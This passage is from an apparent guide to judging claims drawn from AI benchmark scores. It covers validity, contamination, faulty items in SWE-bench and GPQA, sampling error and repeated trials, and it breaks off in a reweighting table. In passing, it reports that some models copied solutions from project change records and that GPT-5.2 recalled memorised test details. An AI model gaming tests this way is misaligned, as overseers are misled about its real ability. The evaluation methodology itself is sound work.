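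| The score directly predicts another criterion | A higher score predicts a higher mark in doctoral qualifying exams | Criterion, as well as content and external |
| The score supports a claim about another criterion through a construct | The system will diagnose patients accurately because the score shows that it reasons well | Construct, including how the constructs involved relate to each other |
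| The claim is about a construct | The system is good at scientific reasoning | Construct above all, with support from the other forms |

Salaudeen and colleagues hold that every form of validity always matters, but that some forms are trivially satisfied on certain routes, for example construct validity on the first route. Consequential validity becomes more pressing on any route once people act on the claim.

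The medical example shows why arguments that rely on constructs are fragile. An evaluator would have to show that GPQA accuracy reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning is closely related to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. This requires a nomological network, a stated and testable set of relations among constructs and measures, which Salaudeen and colleagues say often doesn't exist for AI. It would be simpler to test a range of systems on both GPQA and real cases and check whether higher GPQA scores go with more accurate diagnoses. If they do, an evaluator can judge the tested systems by their results on real cases and use GPQA scores to predict how well new systems will diagnose before they have such results.

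The procedure reflects one side of an old dispute about testing. Samuel Messick treated all evidence of validity as evidence about a construct. As Salaudeen and colleagues recount, the testing specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 that this approach obscures the differences between uses of tests. Lissitz and Samuelsen wanted the evidence to match the test's purpose, whether that was making useful decisions, supporting a theory or having good effects.

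Lissitz and Samuelsen's view suits reusing benchmarks better because it lets evaluators support modest claims without first defining reasoning. Messick's approach still has an advantage when circumstances change. Suppose GPQA scores predicted exam marks across last year's models, and a developer then trains a new model on thousands of GPQA-style questions. The prediction may now fail, but evaluators couldn't tell this from the correlation among the older models. An evaluator who knows why the scores predicted the marks is more likely to notice. It is therefore safest to rely on an unexplained correlation when the new system resembles the ones that supplied the evidence.

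### Three claims from one GPQA score

Salaudeen and colleagues apply their procedure to three increasingly broad claims based on GPQA. Specialists who had or were working towards doctorates wrote GPQA's questions. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes per question. A system based on GPT-4 got 39%. For simplicity, Salaudeen and colleagues use only the evidence in the original GPQA paper, so later studies may have examined what they call unverified.

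The narrowest claim is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures this directly. The gap between specialists' and outsiders' scores is good evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge, at least from people. The rules for selecting questions may have left some topics under-represented, and the GPQA paper doesn't compare the results with other multiple-choice science tests. Salaudeen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the score can support the claim if the questions cover the subject well enough and the claim concerns the same kind of setting. The score also has to be high enough, since the claim would have been false at a score of 39%, however good the test was.

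A broader claim is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific domains. This claim is no longer limited to multiple-choice questions or to the three sciences GPQA covers. GPQA contains no medicine or engineering, and no questions that require a written answer. A system might recognise the right option without being able to produce it. To support the broader claim, we would need evidence that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams, including written ones.

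Salaudeen and colleagues count the accuracy of human specialists as strong support for this broader claim because it provides an outside standard. That seems too generous. The specialists' accuracy shows that people need expertise to answer the questions, but not that a system's GPQA score predicts its score on anything else. Until someone tests that, the evaluator should go back to the narrow claim or present the broader one as a hypothesis.

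The broadest claim is that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisms, and the evidence for it is insufficient. The claim needs support for all five forms of validity, and construct validity is the weakest, because a system could score highly on GPQA either by reasoning well or by having memorised a great deal of science. The GPQA paper tried to rule out simple look-up by giving outsiders web access, but a person with limited time for each question is a poor stand-in for a model that may have read the relevant textbooks in training. The paper also doesn't compare scores with results on dedicated reasoning tests, such as the logic questions in law-school admission exams, or on problems outside science.

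The evidence can also change with time. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the gap between AI systems and specialists discouraged people from exaggerating AI's scientific knowledge, but that models improved quickly on the benchmark. As the gap closes, people become more likely to conclude wrongly from the same 448 questions that a system has a specialist's general competence.

### The ladder of inferences

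Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the argument from score to conclusion into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Readers can use their list to find exactly where an argument fails.

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system will have the same error or rank on further items from the same population | The items are independent of the system, are random draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
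| Extrapolation | It will have the same error or rank on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | The result holds for the task in general, such as image classification | The test problem captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
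| Predictability | The best score so far is the best that any model could achieve | The models are varied enough, there are enough data, and researchers have measured the relevant factors |
| Decision | People should use the scores to choose a course of action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no bad systemic effects |

The narrow GPQA claim needs only generalization, while the claim about specialised scientific domains also needs extrapolation and conceptualization. Claims about reasoning need still more, because nobody can measure reasoning directly. For such abilities, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory that explains the ability and how it relates to other abilities, and for test items that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it.

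These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and a modest claim may need only weaker ones. An evaluator can also support a claim lower in the table without satisfying every row above it. For example, a power company choosing a weather model for its own region, after testing it on that region's weather, has to justify that choice but doesn't have to show that the model forecasts well in general.

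The four routes of Salaudeen and colleagues include no counterpart to predictability, which covers claims that something is impossible. The Fragile Families Challenge shows what such claims require. The contest used data on 4,242 families, covering 12,942 variables, to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds. The best models reached an R² of only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off, where 1 would be perfect. These low scores alone do not establish that people's lives are inherently unpredictable.

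Freiesleben and Zezulka test such inferences in four steps. The researcher defines the intended inference, specifies the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher then repeats these steps with the narrowed inference.

The variety of the 160 Fragile Families entries made it less likely that poor modelling caused the errors. But there were few families compared with the amount of information about each one, so the models may not have had enough examples to learn from. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found other causes of error. Some survey answers were too coarse, and some important facts were missing. For example, one pupil got better grades than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which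 the survey had not recorded. Another study, of people in their forties, predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53.

Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups, though often better than chance. Similarly, the claim "AI cannot do this" needs evidence that the failures persist across varied systems, prompts and tools, and that the test didn't leave out something that would have made success possible. Without that evidence, an evaluator should claim only that the tested systems failed in the set-ups used.

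Narrowing a claim means changing its wording as well as adding a caveat. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a scale that matches the wording of scientific claims to the evidence for them. It observes that much of the evidence from AI systems for science supports only the lower levels of the scale, while public descriptions can use wording closer to the higher levels. A better benchmark score may justify saying that a system performs better under stated constraints, but not that it has discovered how something works.

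### Starting from the evidence or from the concept

Whereas Salaudeen and colleagues let the evaluator start from an existing score, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start with the concept to be measured. They argue that evaluating generative AI is like measuring contested concepts in social science, such as democracy or ideology. Social scientists distinguish the background concept, which covers all its possible meanings, from a systematized concept, an explicit definition that links it to things one can observe. They settle on this definition before they build instruments and take measurements.

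Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. Researchers would choose which groups to consider, then list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals. They could measure how often these patterns occur in a system's output. Because researchers write the definition before building any software, people from these groups can object to it, for example by pointing out that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

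Evaluators who skip this stage may not know what they have measured. Wallach and colleagues note that researchers use both MATH and FrontierMath to assess mathematical reasoning, although the MATH paper describes its subject as problem-solving ability and the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A high score on one benchmark is not necessarily evidence of what the other is meant to measure. Some results on mathematical benchmarks also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning.

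The two approaches start from different points but overlap, because Wallach and colleagues allow evaluators to reuse an existing instrument if they can show that it is valid enough for the new purpose. The main difference is that when it is not valid enough, Wallach and colleagues would revise the instrument or the definition, while Salaudeen and colleagues would also consider a narrower claim. Narrowing the claim is often the only practical option for someone who did not run the tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues allows the people who make claims to be different from those who produce the measurements.

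Starting from the evidence works well for criteria. If a benchmark covers only biology, physics and chemistry, the evaluator can name those subjects in the claim, and readers will understand the restriction. Starting from the evidence is riskier for constructs, because an evaluator can make almost any test fit by redefining the construct. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine someone who interprets reasoning as scientific reasoning and measures it with GPQA. They say this definition is neither valid nor invalid in itself, but becomes a problem if the same person then makes claims about medical reasoning. An evaluator should therefore write down what "reasoning" means before looking for scores that support a claim about it.

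Some users can't accept a narrower claim. A regulator deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk gains little from learning that the model's biology score supports only a claim about multiple-choice questions. The regulator's duties determine which concept has to be measured. Existing scores may supply part of the evidence, but new evidence will have to supply the rest.

### Choosing claims to fit favourable scores

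If evaluators may adjust claims to match the available evidence, a developer could search through many benchmarks, find one where its system did well and write a narrow claim about that result. Freiesleben and Zezulka acknowledge that researchers may choose the benchmarks on which their own models do best. This objection is serious because the resulting claim, such as "M beats N on benchmark 14", can be true and pass every check on the first of the four routes.

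Suppose M and N are equally good, and someone compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, counting a win for M only when it has a lead so large that it would occur by chance only 2.5% of the time. The probability of at least one win is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A reader who hears only about that win will probably think M is better. Narrowing the claim doesn't correct this impression, because the reader still doesn't know the results on the other 19 benchmarks.

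Starting from a concept protects readers only partly, because a developer can choose the definition of mathematical reasoning that suits its system, just as it can choose a benchmark. To protect readers in both cases, the evaluator should write down the claim, the required level and the rule for including benchmarks before seeing the results, and then report the results on every benchmark that meets the rule. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly advise people who will act on a claim to decide beforehand how much risk they can accept.

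Gringras and Salahshoor worked this way in their audit. They registered their hypotheses publicly and specified that a shrinking gap between the models in published papers and the best available ones would count against their thesis. They also reported that one hypothesis failed, because papers with negative conclusions about AI had not tested models significantly further behind than papers with positive conclusions had.

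Evaluators who reuse published scores usually can't fully meet this standard, because they have often seen some of the results already. They can still take a claim suggested by those results and test it on results they haven't seen. If M and N are really equal, M has only a 2.5% chance of winning again on another independent benchmark. Evaluators should also look beyond the scores in a developer's own announcement, since the developer chose which ones to include. A leaderboard that tests every system on the same benchmarks takes that choice away from the developer, although someone still chose the benchmarks.

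## Checking the quality of a benchmark and its scores

Even a modest, carefully worded claim is unsupported if the benchmark behind it is flawed. A score can support the claim that Model M correctly answers at least 80% of graduate-level science questions only if the answer key is right, M did not train on the questions, and there are enough questions for the percentage to be informative. An evaluator who reuses a published score should check these conditions first, because a problem with any of them affects every claim based on the score.

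### Checklists

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, and used a small language model to discard irrelevant papers. Then 29 specialists read the rest and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

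Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% took some of their items from such datasets.

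These percentages are approximate. Pairs of reviewers independently read only 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They applied the checklists to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems.

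| Recommendation | Main points on the checklist | Result for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, a stated scope, separate measurement of its components | Clear definition, but no separate measurement of reading comprehension and reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Controls for unrelated skills, the effect of answer formats, accurate software for extracting answers | Slips in arithmetic can lower scores, and the benchmark has no built-in calculator |
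| Use representative items | A sound sampling method, quality checks, reworded versions of items | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | A record of the reuse, known weaknesses of the old data, comparison of old and new results | Not a concern, because the makers wrote new problems |
| Prepare for contamination | Detection tests, held-out items, a search for source material in training data | No held-out items, and models did much worse on similar new problems |
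| Use statistics to compare models | A justified sample size, uncertainty estimates, information about any human raters, metrics that allow for disagreement among raters | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyse errors | Common failures, their links to unrelated skills, any resulting bias in the scores | No error analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Relevance to real uses, reasons for the tasks and metric, comparison with similar benchmarks, stated limitations | Comparison with other maths sets, but little on how maths problems relate to reasoning in general |

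Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school maths questions, but that its makers should have been clearer where they moved from maths problems to logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues wrote the list mainly for people who build benchmarks, but someone reusing a score can also go through it and look into each point the benchmark's makers missed.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier checklist with more practical detail. It lists 46 good practices, drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. The paper scores 24 benchmarks on each practice, giving 15 points for fully meeting it, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise, and treats an average of 10 as reasonably good. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance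 of their results, and most did not make those results easy to replicate.

A benchmark can get a good BetterBench rating and still have serious faults. The scheme averages the points, so a benchmark that fully met 10 of the 14 design practices and scored zero on the other four would still average 10.7. Those four could include defining the tested ability and validating the automatic scoring. Some practices, such as stating a licence and commenting the code, make a benchmark easier to use without making its scores more accurate. Reuel and colleagues also left out matters that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily verify, such as whether developers could raise their scores without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

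Reviewers in both projects worked mainly from papers, websites and code, so they could easily miss errors in an answer key. A rating of the whole benchmark also can't show which claims its scores support.

### Missing documentation

An evaluator also needs to know what a benchmark contains and how someone ran it. This information is often scattered, and two recent tools try to collect it automatically.

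*Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg et al., 2025) describes a program that writes a standard summary of a benchmark. The program gathers the benchmark's research paper, its Hugging Face page and its entry in Unitxt, a catalogue of datasets and metrics. A language model then fills in sections such as purpose, method and limitations, and another tool adds possible risks. To check the summary, the program splits it into single statements, retrieves the most relevant source passages for each, and scores each statement between 0 (the sources contradict it) and 1 (they support it). Statements with low scores go back to a model for rewriting or to a person for correction.

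The final check catches false statements but not omissions. Hofmann and colleagues imagine a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions on Portuguese. A summary that gave Portuguese as the benchmark's language would pass, because the sources mention Portuguese. The program also can't report a flaw that none of its sources mention.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these summaries with records of test runs and information about the models. Its software matches different names for the same model, then traces each score to a specific metric and part of a benchmark. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, a version of MATH, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The resulting card flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores reported by only one party, and scores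 that differ between sources.

The software checked about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, a description of the test plan and its limits was always missing. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

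Half of the 635 benchmarks had information for at most 3 of the 28 desired documentation fields (10.7%). This figure probably understates how much benchmark makers have documented. Only 211 of the benchmarks had an automatically generated summary, so for many of the others the information may exist in a paper that the software had not yet processed.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, which leaves little opportunity to catch mistakes. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The share was only 7.2% among all pairs that more than one party had reported, so it depends heavily on which results one counts as comparable. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can make two scores on a short test differ by that much even if both parties used the same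 method.

A missing setting doesn't make a score wrong, but it prevents the evaluator from stating the conditions that a testable claim needs.

### Faulty items

A thoroughly documented benchmark can still contain wrong answers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for faulty items in 168 benchmarks. One agent collects each task's instructions, reference answer, tests and software environment. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks for unclear instructions, missing software, wrong answers, and tests that are too strict or too lenient, and must cite the file that supports each finding.

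The agent also rates how serious each problem is. It is instructed to consider whether most of five competent developers, seeing only the task description, would write solutions that the tests accept. A major issue is one that no amount of expertise could overcome. Difficulty alone doesn't count if the task's requirements are clear.

The audit covered 34,285 tasks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% for maths and 14.1% for coding, but 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety, where grading tends to be more complicated. Benchmarks within a field also differed widely. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, had major issues in only 5 of its 198 questions, while Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, had them in 137 of the 500 questions audited.

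The auditing agent makes mistakes too. Experts checked 56 of its major findings on 12 prominent benchmarks, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, the share of tasks with major issues would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. The agent also misses some problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected 21 issues, and the audit fully identified only 14 of them, even with access to records of agents attempting the tasks.

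Auditing one task cost about $0.60 on average, ranging from $0.40 to $0.80 across six benchmarks. Auditing all of GPQA Diamond at the average rate would cost about $120. Evaluators may not need to pay for audits of the benchmarks in the study, because Wang and colleagues published their findings for each task.

An evaluator can use the share of faulty items to work out how far they could distort a score. Suppose a system gets a share s of all items right and a share f of the items are faulty. If it got every faulty item right, its accuracy on the sound ones is lowest, and if it got every faulty item wrong, its accuracy on them is highest. Provided that s lies between f and 1 − f, the limits are:

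(s − f) / (1 − f) ≤ accuracy on sound items ≤ s / (1 − f)

If 5 of a benchmark's 198 questions are faulty, a model that scores 80% has an accuracy between 79.5% and 82.1% on the sound questions. If 137 of 500 questions are faulty, a model that scores 50% could have an accuracy anywhere from 31% to 69% on the sound ones. The first score can still support a claim about the level of performance, but the second can do so only if the evaluator has the results for each question and can leave out the faulty ones.

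When Wang and colleagues did this for agent benchmarks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The new scores aren't necessarily more accurate. An auditing agent that reads about a failed attempt may be biased toward finding fault with the task, and removing hard tasks raises scores even if the tasks aren't faulty. Wang and colleagues found that the agent also flagged many tasks that the tested systems had passed, which makes this bias less likely to explain the whole rise.

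### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified was checked more carefully than most benchmarks, but OpenAI, which created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue's description and the project's code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons it stopped reporting scores.

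The company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix would fail unless the programmer chose that name. In 26 others, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was described.

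OpenAI chose these 138 problems because they were hard to solve, so they are not a representative sample. But the 82 flawed problems among them make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the 362 problems outside the sample may contain more. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. At that level, a two-point gain could come from guessing the unstated requirements rather than better programming.

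OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

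Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Other passes may reflect copying instead of programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

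The two OpenAI audits also show how much an automated audit can miss. When the agent used by Wang and colleagues read only the task materials, it found major issues in 21 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and minor ones in another 36. Even together, these are fewer than OpenAI's engineers found in just 138 of the problems. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent found major issues in 85 tasks, compared with OpenAI's 200 to 249. The standards differed, but a low error rate from an automated audit does not prove that a benchmark is sound.

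Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives results for the 484 problems that work on Epoch AI's systems. An evaluator comparing these scores with a developer's should check that both sets of scores cover the same problems.

### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

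OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they could recall. All three reproduced details of some official fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the fix and exact line numbers for one problem when given only its identifier.

This shows that the models had seen those problems, but not how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. If memory helped GPT-5.2 only with the 31 near-impossible problems, it added at most about six points to the model's score, but it may also have helped with ordinary problems. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress in programming goes beyond this evidence, although contamination and flawed tests together are a good reason not to rely on small gains.

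Questioning a model is one of several ways to detect contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) review the main methods, each of which misses some kinds of contamination.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for strings of words from the test | The training data, which developers seldom publish | Misses paraphrases |
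| Prompt the model to reproduce items or answers | Access to the model | Misses items that influenced the model but that it does not recite |
| Look for items to which the model assigns unusually high probability | The probabilities the model assigns to text | Becomes less reliable when the training data contained a paraphrase |
| Compare the probability of the items in their published order and in shuffled orders | The same probabilities | Misses items that the model saw separately, reworded or in another format |
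| Compare scores on the old items and on similar new ones | New items of equal difficulty | Mistakes a difference in difficulty for contamination |

The order test gives the clearest statistical result. A model that has never seen the benchmark file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order of the items than to any other order. The evaluator can compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with those it assigns to, for example, 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned every item from separate web pages.

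Paraphrases are the main difficulty for most of these methods. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a developer who deletes the exact questions from the training data may leave behind rewordings, fragments of solutions and discussions of the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, a family of open models, and every dataset it examined contained items with the same meaning as test items from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Standard filtering methods did not catch these duplicates.

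*EvalSafetyGap* emphasises that a report of "no contamination detected" is only as reliable as the method and access behind it. The report also applies only to the models tested, since a later model may train on web pages that did not exist at the time. The evaluator should note which detection method was used, what kind of contamination it can find, how often it gives false alarms, and whether the benchmark was released before or after the model's training data ends. Items written after the training data ends are the least likely to be contaminated, although they may still resemble older ones.

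Contamination that affects M and N equally does less harm to a comparison between them than to a claim about either score.

### Sampling error

A score on sound, uncontaminated items still depends on which items the makers happened to include. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent random draws from a larger population, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

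1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 5.6 points. The system's accuracy on all questions of this kind could plausibly be between 74% and 86%, so the score doesn't establish that this accuracy is at least 80%.

Now suppose that M scores 83% and N scores 80%, a difference of about six questions. If the two had answered separate random sets of 198 questions, the margin for the difference between their scores would be about 7.6 points, so M's real advantage could be anywhere from minus 5 to 11 points. To reduce the margin to three points, each model would have to answer about 1,300 questions.

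But both models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so the evaluator needs to look only at those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each such question is as likely to favour M as N. The table shows three ways M could end up six questions ahead.

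| Only M was right | Only N was right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 13 | 7 | 26% |

The same three-point lead is fairly good evidence in the top row that M is better, but very weak evidence in the bottom row. Someone who has only the two total scores can't tell these cases apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Miller argued for such paired comparisons in 2024, and that later work found they can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

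Leaderboards involve many comparisons, which increases the risk that some leads are due to chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that calculates the uncertainty from each model's result on each question. In a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairings.

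The 5.6-point margin is probably also too small. Specialists wrote and selected the GPQA questions, so the questions are not a random sample of graduate-level science. If several questions are variations on one problem, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, and the calculation has to treat each group of related questions as a unit. A model's answers can also vary between runs. Repeating the test reduces this error but not the error from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true margins would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

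An evaluator who claims only that M did better on these 198 questions can ignore the error from choosing questions, but few claims are that narrow.

### Repeated tries

As with agents on OSWorld, a model's score on a single try can hide unreliable performance even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

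The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The main measure is the estimated chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this much stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The calculation applies the pass^k formula from the section on claims to each of the four questions and multiplies the results. If a model gets three of the questions right in all six runs and the fourth right in five, the estimate for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. One failure in 24 answers therefore reduces the family's score from 100% to 33%. This is why small differences widen so much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind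 on the strict measure.

Inconsistency explains only part of the drop from about 97% to about 86%. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. If failures were spread evenly and at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would succeed 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that accuracy, scored 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions. Consistent failures are easier to discover before deployment than occasional ones.

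The results support the claim that, on easy questions that recent models have sometimes failed, a high score on one try can hide a much lower rate of consistent success. They don't show how often these models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong at least once, so the benchmark over-represents questions that cause trouble. They also didn't measure human consistency. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, fewer than the best models did, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat the test.

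Random error also affects the strict measure. The margin of error is 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.2 points for the runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 86.9%, so their ranges overlap. Strict scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

The benchmark needed a lot of checking because even simple questions are hard to write well. After Kelly and colleagues removed questions that people found hard, 251 question families were left. A quality audit then eliminated 115 of them because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or poor variants.

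### Publishing results for each item

Several of these checks require item-level data. Wang and colleagues audited 168 benchmarks but could recalculate scores without the faulty tasks for only five, because only those five had public results for each task. Paired comparisons and measures of consistency need the same data.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that, whenever law and ethics allow, evaluators should publish the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response, all in a common format. Every test run already produces these data, but evaluators usually discard them after calculating the total score. To show that sharing is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

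With an archive of each model's result on each item, researchers can look for items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which may have wrong answer keys. They can also check whether a rise in scores comes from all the items or from a few that may have leaked. These analyses work better with more models. OpenEval has results from 252 models for its best-covered dataset but from only 11 for its least-covered, and 11 results give only a rough estimate of an item's difficulty.

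The most serious objection is that publishing items and answers makes contamination more likely. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by publishing only a table of each model's mark on each numbered item. That table is enough to compare two models properly and to remove items that an audit has found to be faulty, but finding the faulty items requires their text. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private, which protects most of the benchmark but means that outsiders have to trust Google's own audit of the hidden questions.

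## Checking whether the test items cover the claim

A benchmark with a correct answer key and many items can still leave out most of what a claim is about, and its name and description are poor guides to what it covers. A software firm that wants to know whether Model M can do its programming work will find many benchmarks described as coding tests, but the items may all be short exercises in a language the firm rarely uses. To check content validity, the evaluator has to compare the items with the work named in the claim.

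### Comparing items with the work

The evaluator starts by dividing the work into parts and estimating each part's share of the total. A record of past work is usually the best source. The software firm could sort last year's completed jobs by programming language, by size, and by whether they added a feature, fixed a bug or closed a security hole. The firm should write this list before anyone reads the benchmark, because a person who has already seen the items may forget the parts of the work that the items leave out.

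The next step is to assign each item to the parts of the claim it tests. One item can belong to several parts, so the evaluator should count combinations too. A benchmark with 20 items in the language Go and 20 security items may contain no security problems in Go.

Some parts of the work will have few test items or none. The larger their share of the work, the more this matters. A part with no items that makes up 2% of the work can change the expected success rate by at most 2 points. If it makes up 80%, the score is almost useless for predicting how the system will do.

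The evaluator also has to check whether the items require anything besides the ability in the claim. A system that is good at Go can still fail a Go item by using the wrong output format. In SWE-bench Verified, a system can fail by not guessing a function name that the item doesn't state. Items can also leave out a difficult part of the real work, such as finding out what the customer wants.

### Reweighting a score for a firm that uses Go

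Suppose 80% of the firm's jobs are in Go and 20% are in Python. Model M scored 81.5% on an invented benchmark of 200 items, mostly in Python.

| Language | Share of the firm's work | Benchmark items | Share that M solved |
|---|---|---|---|
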